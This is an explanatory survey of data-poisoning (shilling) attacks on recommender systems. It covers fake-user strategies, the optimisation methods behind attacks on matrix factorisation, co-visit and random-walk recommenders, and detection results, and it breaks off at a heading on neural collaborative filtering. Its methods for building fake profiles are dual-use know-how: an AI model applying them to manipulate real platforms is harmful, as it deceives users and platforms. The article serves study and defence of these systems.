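# Poisoning attacks on neural and graph-based recommender systems

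## How recommenders learn from users and how fake users mislead them

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large catalogue, the few items a particular person is likely to want, such as films on Netflix, videos on YouTube or products on Amazon. Most recommenders base their picks on the recorded behaviour of all their users, and most of the services that run them let anyone sign up. In a poisoning attack, the attacker exploits this by opening accounts and giving them ratings or clicks chosen to change what the system recommends. The system then trains on the false data together with the genuine data. Some papers call this a shilling attack or an injection attack. The accounts are *fake users*, and the item the attacker wants more people to see is the *target item*.

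Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, noted that Amazon had already found its recommenders open to abuse at least twice. Their research group ran the film recommender MovieLens, whose ratings later attack papers still use. They suspected, correctly, that different algorithms would react differently to the same fake users. The question is still not fully settled, because the algorithms keep changing and an attack that works on one may have little effect on the next.

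### Learning from a table of users and items

A recommender learns from a matrix with one row per user and one column per item. With explicit feedback, an entry is a rating, such as one to five stars. With implicit feedback, it is 1 if the user clicked, bought or watched the item and 0 otherwise. Implicit data are easier to collect but harder to interpret. He, Nie and colleagues (2017) point out in *Neural Collaborative Filtering* that a 1 does not mean that the user liked the item, and a 0 may only mean that the user never came across it.

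Nearly all of the matrix is empty, and the recommender's job is to rank the items in the gaps. Collaborative filtering does this by assuming that people who behaved alike in the past will go on doing so. The oldest version looks up a user's nearest neighbours and borrows their opinions. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a 2005 workshop paper, give a small example with ratings between 0 and 1. Alice wants a book recommendation, and Eve wants the system to recommend Item 6, which is hers. These are some of the rows:

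| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 6 | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
| User 3 (genuine) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 (genuine) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Attack 1 (fake) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Attack 4 (fake) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

Without Eve's accounts, Alice's nearest neighbour is User 3, who hated the book (Item 6), and the system predicts a rating of 0.0. Eve's first fake user copies Alice's ratings exactly and adds a 1.0 for Item 6, which raises the prediction to 1.0. Using three neighbours does not help Alice, because two of the three are now Eve's fake users.

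Matrix factorisation drops the neighbours. It gives every user and every item an *embedding*, a short list of numbers, and scores a pair by the dot product of the two lists:

$$\hat{x}_{ui} = \mathbf{w}_u \cdot \mathbf{h}_i = \sum_{f=1}^{k} w_{uf}\, h_{if}$$

With embeddings of length two, for example, a user might have (0.9, 0.2), a western (1.0, 0.1) and a musical (0.1, 1.0). The western scores 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92 and the musical 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.29, so the western ranks higher. Training sets the numbers in the embeddings by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them until the scores fit the matrix.

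For implicit data the usual measure of fit is Bayesian Personalized Ranking, or BPR, from Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*. It penalises the model whenever an item *j* that the user has not touched scores close to, or above, an item *i* that the user has:

$$L = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

(The full version adds a term that keeps the embeddings small.) If the user above watched the western and not the musical, the difference is 0.63 and the penalty is 0.43. If the user had watched the musical and not the western, the difference would be -0.63, the penalty would be 1.06, and training would change the embeddings more.

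Each training step moves the embeddings of a user and an item they clicked towards each other, and a fake user can exploit this. Suppose a fake user clicks a western and the target item. Training draws the fake user towards the western and the target item towards the fake user, so the target drifts to where it scores highly for people who like westerns. The genuine users' rows of the matrix don't change. The western is a *filler item*, which a fake user rates to look ordinary or to tie the target item to genuine users.

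### From neighbours to graphs

Neighbourhood methods became automatic in 1994. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) described matrix factorisation as superior to them, based on results from the Netflix Prize, an open contest in predicting film ratings. In 2017, He and colleagues introduced neural collaborative filtering, which replaced the dot product with a neural network that learns how to combine the user and item embeddings. Graph models came next. They treat users and items as nodes and draw an edge for every interaction. Before scoring, they mix each node's embedding with those of its neighbours, a step called propagation. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Ying, He and colleagues, 2018) presented PinSage, an early large graph model built for the image-bookmarking site Pinterest, on a graph of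 3 billion bookmarks and boards joined by 18 billion edges. *Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to the plain user-item graph with a model called NGCF. *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) removed two of NGCF's neural components, and the simpler model did about 16% better on average.

Progress in recommender models has not been steady. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) showed that a carefully configured dot product largely outperformed the learned network meant to replace it, and both NGCF and LightGCN returned to the dot product for their final score. For an attacker, the more important change is in how clicks affect the model. A click affects matrix factorisation and neural collaborative filtering only through the training loss, but in a graph model it is also an edge along which embeddings travel,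 so a fake click influences the model in both ways. Attack research has followed the models from one type to the next, as Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey, *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. The attacker's usual aim is promotion, which means getting the target item into as many people's recommendations as possible. Demotion is the reverse. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) treats demotion as a special case of promotion, since promoting enough rival items will push the unwanted one off the lists. With implicit feedback, this is nearly the only way to demote an item, because a fake user can't give a bad rating. Other attacks are meant to spoil everyone's recommendations, and *Poisoning Attacks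 and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) associates these with competing platforms.

Attackers are limited in how many fake users they can add and how many items each can rate, because creating accounts takes effort and an account with thousands of ratings is easy to spot. Papers report the number of fake users as a percentage of genuine ones, called the *attack size*. Fang and colleagues use a default of 3%, with ten filler items per fake user. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), who introduced the CLeaR attack in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, allow 1%, and no fake user may be more active than the average genuine one. Early work set looser limits. Lam and Riedl's fake users rated all 3,404 films in the catalogue, so their results are not directly comparable with later ones.

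Even an attacker limited to a few fake users with short profiles has a vast number of possible profile sets to choose from. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate this number as roughly the catalogue size raised to the product of the profile length and the number of fake users. MovieLens 100K, a small public dataset, has 943 users and 1,682 films. Adding nine fake users with ten filler items each gives 1,682 to the power 90, or about 10 to the power 290, possible sets. No attacker can try them all, so an attack either approximates the best set or follows a rule of thumb.

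Knowledge is the part of the threat model where the papers become hard to compare. The recommender under attack, trained on genuine and fake data together, is the *victim model*. Everyone agrees that a white-box attacker knows it fully. Below that the labels come apart:

| | Attacker knows the data and the full model | Attacker knows the data and the algorithm, but not its parameters | Attacker knows the data, but not the algorithm |
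|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | white-box | grey-box | black-box |
| Wang and colleagues (CLeaR) | white-box | – | black-box |
| Xie and colleagues (SharpAP) | – | – | grey-box |

So a "black-box" result from 2018 and a "grey-box" result from 2026 can describe the same situation. Xie and colleagues also call the hidden victim a black-box model. An attacker here usually trains a *surrogate model* as a stand-in for the victim, designs the fake data on it, and hopes the data will also work on the real one.

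The attacker in the last column still has a lot of information, since they can see what genuine users rated or clicked. Fang and colleagues say that the rating matrix is usually public, and Xie and colleagues point to public user profiles. That is plausible for star ratings displayed next to a username, but much less so for clicks and viewing histories, which usually only the platform holds. Most of the newer models train on clicks.

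### Attacks by fixed rule

The simplest attacks are designed without regard to the recommender's algorithm. Each fake user gives the target item the top rating, and the attacks differ only in their filler items.

- In the *random attack* the fake user picks filler items at random and rates them around the average of the whole dataset. Lam and Riedl used a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1, which matched MovieLens.
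- In the *average attack* the fake user rates each filler item around that item's own average. This takes more knowledge, though many sites display such averages, and it makes the fake user resemble more genuine people.
- In the *bandwagon attack* some of the filler items are bestsellers. So many people have rated those that the fake profile overlaps with almost anyone's.

With implicit feedback, the random and average attacks become the same attack, because a click has no rating for the attacker to choose. O'Mahony (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the data.

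### Counting success

Most papers measure an attack's success by the *hit ratio* (HR@K), the share of genuine users whose K recommended items include the target item. Suppose a service has 2,000 genuine users and shows each ten items. Before the attack, the target item appears on 4 lists, so HR@10 is 4/2,000, or 0.002. Afterwards it appears on 90, and HR@10 is 0.045. One can report this as a rise of 4.3 percentage points or, more alarmingly, as a 22-fold increase.

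The best-known number in this literature comes from Fang and colleagues, who report that with 1% fake users their optimised attack got a target item recommended to 580 times more people "in certain scenarios". That result is for Amazon Instant Video, a dataset of 5,073 users, and for target items that had at most five ratings before the attack. HR@10, the share of users with the target item in their top ten recommendations, rose from 0.01% to 5.76%, or from about half a person to about 292. These are averages over ten target items, so the starting value represents about five appearances in over 50,000 lists. One appearance more or less would have changed the multiplier by about a hundred.

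It is a real effect all the same, but the fixed rules belong next to it. On the same items the random attack reached 0.0317, the average attack 0.0323 and the bandwagon attack 0.0314. By the same arithmetic the crudest attack available achieves a 317-fold increase, and optimisation does a little under twice as well. (The bandwagon figure probably undersells that attack. In this version only one filler item in ten was special, and the choice went by high average rating, where the original idea was to pick items that many people had rated.)

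On MovieLens 100K, by contrast, unpopular target items stayed at a hit ratio of zero under all three fixed rules, even with 5% fake users. The optimised attack with 1% reached 0.0042, or about four of 943 people. Fang and colleagues suspect that sparser data are easier to attack, and the average number of ratings per item supports this. The average item in the Amazon data has 4.5 ratings, so 51 fake users lift the target far above the average. The average MovieLens film has 59 ratings, and 1% of users there is only nine fake users.

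The algorithm matters at least as much as the dataset. Lam and Riedl tested their fake users on two neighbourhood methods, one that compares users and one that compares items, and measured how many of 22 target films appeared in a user's top 40. Adding 100 average-attack accounts to 7,463 genuine users raised that number from 0.57 to more than eleven on the user-based method, but only from 0.24 to about a half on the item-based method. A random attack meant to *demote* the films made the item-based method recommend them over three times as often. Burke and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to the fact that an attacker writes a fake user's entire row but can only add entries to an item's column, where the genuine ratings remain. They also sketch a different attack for the item-based method. Lam and Riedl expected that an attacker who knew an algorithm in detail could target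 its weakness and achieve the same effect with fewer resources.

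## Early attacks fitted to one algorithm: matrix factorisation, co-visits and random walks

An attacker who knows a recommender's algorithm can fit an attack to it by calculating how the recommendations would respond to each change in the fake data, then making the changes that help the target item most. The random, average and bandwagon attacks skip this calculation, so their fake users look the same on every system. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers worked out the calculation for matrix factorisation, co-visit counts, random walks on a graph and nearest neighbours. The attacker's gain from it varies widely with the dataset and the number of fake users, and in one important test the gain disappears when the algorithm changes.

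### Matrix factorisation and the two-level problem

Against matrix factorisation, the attacker chooses the fake ratings but has no direct say in the embeddings that the model learns from them. To judge a set of fake ratings, then, the attacker has to work out the result of a training run that has not happened yet. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, wrote this down as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

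$$\max_{\tilde{M}} \; R\big(\hat{M}(\Theta^*)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \; L(\Theta;\, M, \tilde{M})$$

M stands for the genuine ratings, M̃ for the fake ones, Θ for all the embeddings and L for the training loss. The right-hand side is ordinary training, which yields the embeddings Θ* that the model uses to predict the ratings M̂. The attacker looks for the fake ratings that maximise R, the attacker's payoff from those predictions. This is usually called a bilevel problem, and Xie and colleagues still start from it in 2026.

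An attacker who wants to degrade the system can maximise the total change in its predictions. For promotion, Li and colleagues maximise the sum of the target item's predicted ratings over all genuine users. An attacker can also combine the two objectives, for instance by promoting one item while changing the other predictions as little as possible, to make the attack harder to detect. In every case, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the ratings, the algorithm and its settings, because they are studying the worst case.

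No formula gives the best fake ratings, so Li and colleagues climb towards them step by step:

1. Give each fake user a random set of items and random ratings.
2. Train the model on the genuine and fake ratings together.
3. For each fake rating, calculate how much a small increase would raise or lower the payoff. These numbers make up the gradient.
4. Move every fake rating a small step in the direction that raises the payoff, and cut it back if it has left the allowed range.
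5. Return to step 2, until the ratings stop changing.

The method is projected gradient ascent, or PGA; "projected" refers to the cutting back. Step 3 is the hard one, because the embeddings depend on the fake ratings only by way of training. Li and colleagues use the fact that once training has finished, no small change to an item's embedding would reduce the loss any further. This condition is an equation that ties the embedding to the ratings the item has received, and differentiating it gives

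$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{v}_j}{\partial \tilde{M}_{ij}} = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{k} \mathbf{u}_{k}\mathbf{u}_{k}^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\mathbf{u}_i$$

where **v**ⱼ is the embedding of the item, **u**ᵢ that of the fake user, and λ the strength of the penalty that keeps embeddings small. The sum runs over everyone who rated the item, genuine or fake.

A fake rating has much more effect on an item that few people have rated. To see this in the formula, suppose each embedding is a single number, every user's number is 1, and λ is 0.1. If four genuine users and one fake user have rated an item, raising the fake rating by one star raises the item's number, and so everyone's predicted rating for it, by 1/5.1, or 0.20 stars. If 59 genuine users and the fake user have rated it, the same change raises predictions by 1/60.1, or 0.017 stars. Films in MovieLens 100K have 59 ratings on average.

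The formula simplifies training by holding the genuine users' embeddings fixed. In a real training run, a change to an item's embedding also changes the embeddings of the users who rated it, which then affect other items, and so on. Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, later objected that existing attacks did not solve the two-level problem precisely.

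Even with an approximate gradient, PGA raised the prediction error on a MovieLens dataset of 20 million ratings more than the other attacks that Li and colleagues tried. It was also better at pushing up a chosen film's ratings than fake users who gave random ratings to random films. But PGA optimises only the ratings, and its fake users still pick their films at random. Real people don't, so a simple paired t-test on which films users had rated told the fake users apart from genuine ones.

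Li and colleagues therefore built a variant whose fake ratings start from values based on the average and spread of each film's ratings. Each step combines the attack gradient with a pull back towards those starting values and some random noise. At the end, each fake user keeps only the most extreme ratings. The variant was slightly less effective as an attack, but the t-test could no longer distinguish its fake users from genuine ones. This is limited evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because a t-test on rated items is about the weakest detector a platform could use.

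A more serious weakness is the payoff. Raising a film's predicted rating from two stars to three for every user improves the sum considerably, and nobody's recommendations change if the tenth film on each list stands at 4.5. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, make a similar criticism and call the attack's effect on such lists unsatisfactory. (They describe its goal as changing all the missing ratings in the matrix. That is fair to the spoiling attack and a little unfair to the promotion attack, which does single out an item but adds up its ratings where it should be counting lists.)

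### Fake co-visits

Some recommenders use co-visits instead of ratings or embeddings. They count how often the same visitor looks at two items, adjust the count for the popularity of both, and show next to each item the items with the highest adjusted counts. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked these systems by adding fake co-visits. The attacker may not need accounts, because some of these systems count visits from anyone.

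Co-visitation recommenders have no training step, so the attacker has no inner problem to solve and can calculate the attack much more easily. The attacker picks *anchor items*, whose recommendation lists should include the target item, and decides how many fake co-visits to allocate to each. Yang and colleagues express this as a linear optimisation problem with a fixed budget, which standard methods solve well. In an example from their slides, ten fake co-visits between items 3 and 1 and another ten between items 3 and 4 put item 3 on the lists for items 1 and 4. To demote a target item, the attacker uses the same method to promote rival items, which then push the target off the lists.

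An insider would have the full table of co-visits, but what an outsider can see differs from site to site. At the time, outsiders could see recommendation lists and view counts on YouTube, but only the lists on Amazon and eBay. Yang and colleagues had these attackers use public information to estimate the data they couldn't see.

Yang and colleagues then tried the attacks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, repeatedly adding co-visits and checking the recommendations over about 21 days. They measured the chance that a random visitor would see the target item, and they report that the attacks were feasible and effective. This evidence is valuable because the other attacks in this early group were tried only on downloaded datasets, with the researchers' own recommenders and no security team watching. The results apply to the five live recommenders as they were in or before early 2017.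 The proposed remedies included CAPTCHAs, ignoring visits from people without an account, and showing rounded view counts, such as "3500+" for 3,827, to give attackers less precise data for their calculations.

### A random walk in place of a trained model

The attack behind the 580-fold increase on Amazon Instant Video belongs to Fang and colleagues, who fitted it to a recommender that ranks items by a random walk. They name eBay and Huawei's app store as users of graph-based recommenders. Users and items are again the nodes of a graph, and each rating is an edge, with the number of stars as its weight. To find recommendations for Alice, it sends an imaginary walker out from her node. At each step the walker either jumps back to Alice, with probability *a*, or follows an edge, choosing highly weighted edges more often. In the long run the walker spends a fixed share of its time at each node,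 and these shares satisfy

$$\mathbf{p} = (1-a)\,Q\,\mathbf{p} + a\,\mathbf{e}$$

Here **p** lists the shares, Q holds the probabilities of stepping from one node to another, and **e** is 1 for Alice and 0 for every other node. The system recommends the items with the largest shares among those Alice has not rated. In the main tests, *a* is 0.3.

The random-walk equation has no embeddings or trained parameters, so a fake rating acts only as an edge in the graph. "Graph-based" in the title of Fang and colleagues' paper therefore means something quite different than it does for LightGCN, which learns embeddings.

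A small example shows what a fake edge does. Alice has rated a western, Bob has rated the western and a musical, and nobody has rated the target item. Each fake user rates the western and the target. All ratings are five stars. For Alice the shares come out as follows:

| Fake users | Western | Musical | Target item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.339 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.027 | 0.054 |

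Alice already knows the western, so the system chooses between the musical and the target. One fake user brings the target level with the musical, and a second puts it ahead. By then the musical has lost more than half of its share of the walker's visits, although its only rating hasn't changed. The shares always add up to one, so visits to the fake users and the target leave a smaller share for the rest of the graph.

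### Making the hit ratio smooth

What the attacker would like to maximise is the hit ratio, but gradient methods can't work with it directly. If the target moves up from 500th place to 12th on somebody's list of candidates, HR@10 stays exactly the same, so there is no slope to follow. Fang and colleagues replace it with a loss that changes gradually. For a user *u* with recommended items L, and a target item *t*, the loss is

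$$\ell_u = \sum_{i \in L} g(p_{ui} - p_{ut}), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

with *b* set to 0.01. Each item on the list contributes almost 1 if it is far ahead of the target and almost 0 if it is far behind. In Alice's case, where the list is just the musical, the loss is 0.997 without fake users, 0.5 with one and 0.06 with two.

*g* is about 80 times steeper at the tie than at the start, so the optimisation concentrates mainly on users for whom the target is already close to getting on the list. The objective used by Li and colleagues instead gives every predicted star the same weight, whether or not it can change a list.

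Fang and colleagues add up the losses of all genuine users who have not rated the target item. They then look for the weights **w** of one fake user's edges that minimise

$$F(\mathbf{w}) = \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_u \ell_u$$

The squared term discourages large weights, and the constant λ sets the balance between this term and the rest of the objective. At this stage a weight can be any number from zero to five, because restricting weights to whole stars would again rule out the use of gradients.

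The remaining task is to find out how the walk responds to a change in one weight *w*. Differentiating the walk equation gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{p}}{\partial w} = (1-a)\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w}\,\mathbf{p} + (1-a)\,Q\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{p}}{\partial w}$$

On the right-hand side, the term with ∂Q/∂w covers the walkers that the new weight diverts immediately, and the other term covers where they go afterwards. The unknown appears on both sides, as **p** does in the walk equation, and both equations can be solved by putting a guess into the right-hand side and repeating with the result until it settles. Unlike the formula for matrix factorisation, this one includes every knock-on effect, which is the practical advantage of attacking a recommender that doesn't learn anything.

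### One fake user at a time

Optimising all the fake users together would be too hard, so Fang and colleagues add them one by one. For each new fake user, they solve for the weights with the earlier fake users already in the graph. The fake user gives the target item the top rating, and the ten items with the largest weights become the filler items. Fang and colleagues then discard the weights and assign the filler ratings as in the average attack, because they consider the weights too approximate to serve as ratings and want the fake user to resemble more people.

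This is the reverse of PGA, which chooses items at random and optimises the ratings. The difference became important as recommenders moved from ratings to clicks, because PGA in this form would have no ratings to optimise, while the choice of filler items still matters as much as before.

Adding filler items does not always help the attack. As Fang and colleagues added them, the hit ratio fell on MovieLens, while on the Amazon data it rose and then fluctuated. They leave the explanation open. One possible explanation is that each filler item gives a walker another way to reach the fake user, but also another way to leave without visiting the target. If a fake user gives the target five stars and ten filler items 3.6 stars each, a walker that follows an edge from the fake user has a 12% chance (5 in 41) of going to the target. With twenty filler items, the chance is 6%.

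### How much the fitting gained

The main results are for attackers who know the ratings, the algorithm and the restart probability. On Amazon Instant Video, HR@10 for a random target item starts at 0.0019. The average attack was the best of the fixed rules at every attack size:

| Attack size | Average attack | Fang and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0185 | 0.0323 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 0.0397 | 0.0625 | 1.6 |
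| 3% | 0.1472 | 0.1828 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 0.2775 | 0.2966 | 1.1 |

The lead shrinks similarly for unpopular target items, from 1.8 times the average attack's hit ratio at 1% to 1.1 times at 5%.

The optimised attack has a real lead at 1%, but on this dataset it means needing only about twenty fewer fake users. Linear interpolation between the average attack's results at 1% and 3% suggests that the average attack would match the optimised attack's 0.0625 at an attack size of roughly 1.4%. By 5%, the optimised attack has little advantage. A plausible reason is that about 250 fake users with ten random filler items each already cover around a fifth of the catalogue, so random walks encounter them throughout the graph.

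The fitted attack works much better on MovieLens 100K. With 1% fake users (nine profiles), it raises HR@10 for random targets from 0.0022 to 0.0069, while no fixed rule exceeds 0.0052 even with 5% (47 profiles). The difference is still small, since the target appears in the top ten for six or seven of the 943 users rather than about five. The attack also tends to place the target nearer the top of the list. With 3% fake users, its hit ratio was about twice the best rival's in the top twenty and about nine times the best rival's in the top five.

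Fang and colleagues compared their attack with others, including a version of the co-visit attack that they adapted by using Yang and colleagues' method to choose filler items for fake users. For random target items on the Amazon data, the adapted attack's hit ratios were almost identical to the random attack's at every attack size. Fang and colleagues attributed this to the co-visit attack being designed for another type of recommender. One would expect their own attack to have the same problem on other types of recommender.

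### Detecting the fake users

A platform could try to remove fake users before it computes recommendations. Fang and colleagues tested a detector that uses only ratings. It measures, for example, how far a user's ratings lie from each item's average, with extra weight on rarely rated items, and checks whether the user's top-rated items stand apart from the rest. It then compares the user with 150 known fake users and 150 genuine ones, and classifies the user by the closest matches. The test favours the defender because the known fake users come from the same attack that the detector is meant to catch.

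The detector still missed many of the fake users. On Amazon Instant Video it missed 22% of the fitted attack's fake users at an attack size of 1%, and 50% at 5%. On MovieLens it missed between 16% and 46%. Optimisation did not consistently make the fake users harder to find. At 1% on the Amazon data, the detector missed 29% of the average attack's fake users, slightly more than the fitted attack's 22%, while on MovieLens it missed 23%, against 39% for the fitted attack.

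On the Amazon data, detection wrongly flagged 7% of the 5,073 genuine users, or about 355 people. Fang and colleagues describe this share as small, but detection caught only about 39 of the roughly 50 fake users, so nine out of ten flagged accounts would be genuine. To act on the flags, the platform would have to remove those genuine customers too, or at least stop giving them personal recommendations.

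Removing the flagged accounts weakened the attacks. At an attack size of 1%, HR@10 for random targets on the Amazon data fell from 0.0625 to 0.0197 for the fitted attack and from 0.0397 to 0.0098 for the average attack. These figures are not perfectly comparable, because the hit ratio without any attack also differs between the two tests (0.0008 and 0.0019). At 5%, the fitted attack still reached 0.1788 with the detector in place, so the detector would hinder a small attacker somewhat but do little to stop a large one.

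### The same fake users on a different algorithm

An attacker may know that a site uses random walks without knowing the restart probability. Fang and colleagues designed fake users for a restart probability of 0.3 and tested them on random walks with other values. The attack became somewhat less effective but was still much more effective than attacks based on fixed rules.

Fang and colleagues also tested their attack, which was fitted to a random-walk recommender, on matrix factorisation. On Amazon Instant Video, at an attack size of 1%, the fake users raised HR@10 from 0.0001 to 0.4158, a far larger effect than on the random walk. But the average attack reached 0.4149, a difference of about five users out of 5,073, and at 3% and 5% the fitted attack was slightly behind. On MovieLens, the fitted attack was level at 1% and had a modest lead at 3% and 5% (0.0226 against 0.0198 for the best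 fixed rule at 5%). Fang and colleagues conclude that their attack transfers to matrix factorisation. It does, but the random attack transfers just as well. The largest multiplier they discuss, about 4,000, comes from the 1% test on Amazon Instant Video, where fitting the attack contributed almost nothing.

Filler items matter little here. Fang and colleagues point out that the attack leaves the target with many ratings, and the formula from Li and colleagues suggests why that makes the filler unimportant. If the target has only a handful of genuine ratings, its embedding comes almost entirely from the 50 or so fake users who gave it five stars. The model then learns to predict high ratings for it from everyone, almost regardless of what else the fake users rated.

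In 2020, Fang, Gong and Liu fitted an attack to matrix factorisation. They kept the smooth loss and still added fake users one at a time, but made two changes. First, they penalised the absolute size of the weights, which makes it easier to end up with few filler items. Second, they limited the loss to the genuine users whose ratings most influence predictions for the target item. To find these users, the attack estimates how the predictions would shift if a user's ratings were missing from the training data, without retraining the model. With 0.5% fake users on data from the review site Yelp, a random target item reached 150 times more people, and the attack outperformed the others in the comparison.

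A counter-example on transfer comes from the oldest family of recommenders. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, built UNAttack for systems that borrow the opinions of a user's nearest neighbours. Its procedure closely follows that of Fang and colleagues, with a loss that fits the new algorithm:

$$\ell_u = (1-\lambda)\sum_{v \in S}\sigma(s_{uv}-s_{uf}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i \in L}\sigma(p_{ui}-p_{ut})$$

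The sum over S, the current neighbours of user *u*, shrinks as the fake user *f* becomes more similar to *u* than they are. The sum over L shrinks as the target's predicted score overtakes the scores of the recommended items. The loss needs both sums because a fake user who never becomes anyone's neighbour has no influence. On MovieLens, random and average attacks with up to 2% fake users left the hit ratio unchanged at 0.0057, while UNAttack with 2% raised it to 0.0911. All of these attacks did worse when the recommender measured similarity by the distance between two users' ratings instead of the angle between them, because it is easy for a fake user to match the direction of a genuine user's ratings but much harder to get close to them.

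Chen and colleagues then tried the same method on two models that it was not designed for: matrix factorisation trained with the BPR loss, and neural collaborative filtering (NCF). The results at an attack size of 1% look very different from those of Fang and colleagues:

| Fitted attack | Victim model | Average attack | Co-visit attack | Fitted attack's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | random walk | 0.0397 | 0.0378 | 0.0625 |
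| Fang and colleagues | matrix factorisation | 0.4149 | 0.4145 | 0.4158 |
| Chen and colleagues | nearest neighbours | 0.0230 | 0.0437 | 0.1304 |
| Chen and colleagues | BPR matrix factorisation | 0.0875 | 0.2890 | 0.3651 |
| Chen and colleagues | NCF | 0.0153 | 0.1519 | 0.2946 |

(All rows are for random target items on Amazon video data. Fang and colleagues count the top ten recommendations. Chen and colleagues count the top twenty, on a smaller selection of users, and leave out people who had already rated the target.)

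UNAttack kept its lead on both models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that all collaborative filtering learns correlations between users, and different algorithms may learn similar ones. But this doesn't explain why the attack on random walks lost its lead. The difference is probably due to the training loss. The matrix factorisation that Fang and colleagues attacked predicts star ratings, so fifty top ratings are enough to raise the target's predicted rating for everyone. BPR learns which items a user prefers to others, so the target rises most when the fake users' filler items link it to real users' tastes. Random filler items don't move it in any consistent direction.

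There is reason for caution about UNAttack's results, because it was compared only with the fixed rules and the co-visit attack. A comparison with Li and colleagues' PGA or with the attack on random walks would have been more informative. Some of the numbers are also odd. On BPR with the Amazon data, doubling the random attack's fake users from 1% to 2% reportedly cuts its hit ratio from 0.0874 to 0.0132, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

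Chen and colleagues also conclude that NCF is more robust than BPR, because adding 2% fake users to the Amazon data multiplied the hit ratio by about 59 on NCF and 123 on BPR. Most of that gap comes from the models' different hit ratios before the attack. After the attack, the hit ratios were 0.3260 on NCF and 0.4082 on BPR, and on MovieLens the two models' hit ratios were identical. The fake users were designed to attack nearest-neighbour recommenders, so these results don't show how well NCF would resist an attack designed for it. Fang and colleagues had left such attacks to future work in 2018, along with attacks on graph convolutional recommenders such as PinSage.

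## The 2021 attack on neural collaborative filtering

Attacks designed for neural collaborative filtering followed in 2020 and 2021. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack built for NeuMF, the most accurate model in the 2017 paper that introduced neural collaborative filtering. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues calls this attack DLAttack. It beat older attacks by a wide margin on MovieLens 100K and by smaller margins on two other datasets. It is hard to say how much of this advantage comes from fitting the attack to a neural network, partly because the older attacks in the comparison were weak.

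### How NeuMF scores an item

He et al. designed NeuMF because they considered the dot product too rigid. In their example of four users, the fourth has most in common with the first, less with the third and least with the second. But if embeddings have only two numbers, placing the fourth user closest to the first also places that user closer to the second than to the third. Longer embeddings would solve this but could fit noise in the data, so He et al. used a neural network instead.

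NeuMF, short for neural matrix factorisation, has two branches, and each keeps its own embeddings for every user and item. The dot-product branch multiplies a user's embedding and an item's embedding number by number, so (0.9, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.1) give (0.9, 0.02). The network branch puts the two embeddings end to end and passes them through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and replaces negative results with zero. The output layer then joins the branches:

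$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \sigma\Big(\mathbf{h}\cdot\big[\,\mathbf{p}_u^{G}\odot\mathbf{q}_i^{G}\;;\;\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{p}_u^{M},\mathbf{q}_i^{M})\,\big]\Big)$$

Here **p** and **q** are the user's and the item's embeddings, and G and M mark the dot-product and network branches. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, MLP is the network's layers, and **h** is a list of learned weights. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the weights in **h** were all 0 for the network branch and all 1 for the dot-product branch, the expression inside σ would be an ordinary dot product.

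The network branch could not personalize its rankings without replacing negative numbers with zero. Suppose one number is 1 for users who like westerns and another is 1 for films that are westerns, and both are 0 otherwise. A layer can compute max(0, user + film − 1), which is 1 only when a user who likes westerns is paired with a western. Without this step, or without hidden layers, the branch could only add a user score to a film score, so it would rank films the same way for everyone. On MovieLens, He and colleagues found that a branch without hidden layers ranked films no better than a popularity list.

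NeuMF trains on each user's clicks, labelled 1, and on four random unclicked items per click, labelled 0. A fake user's click on the target item therefore changes the embeddings in both branches and the weights of the network and the output layer. Every user's score for every item depends on those shared weights.

### The gap in the earlier attacks

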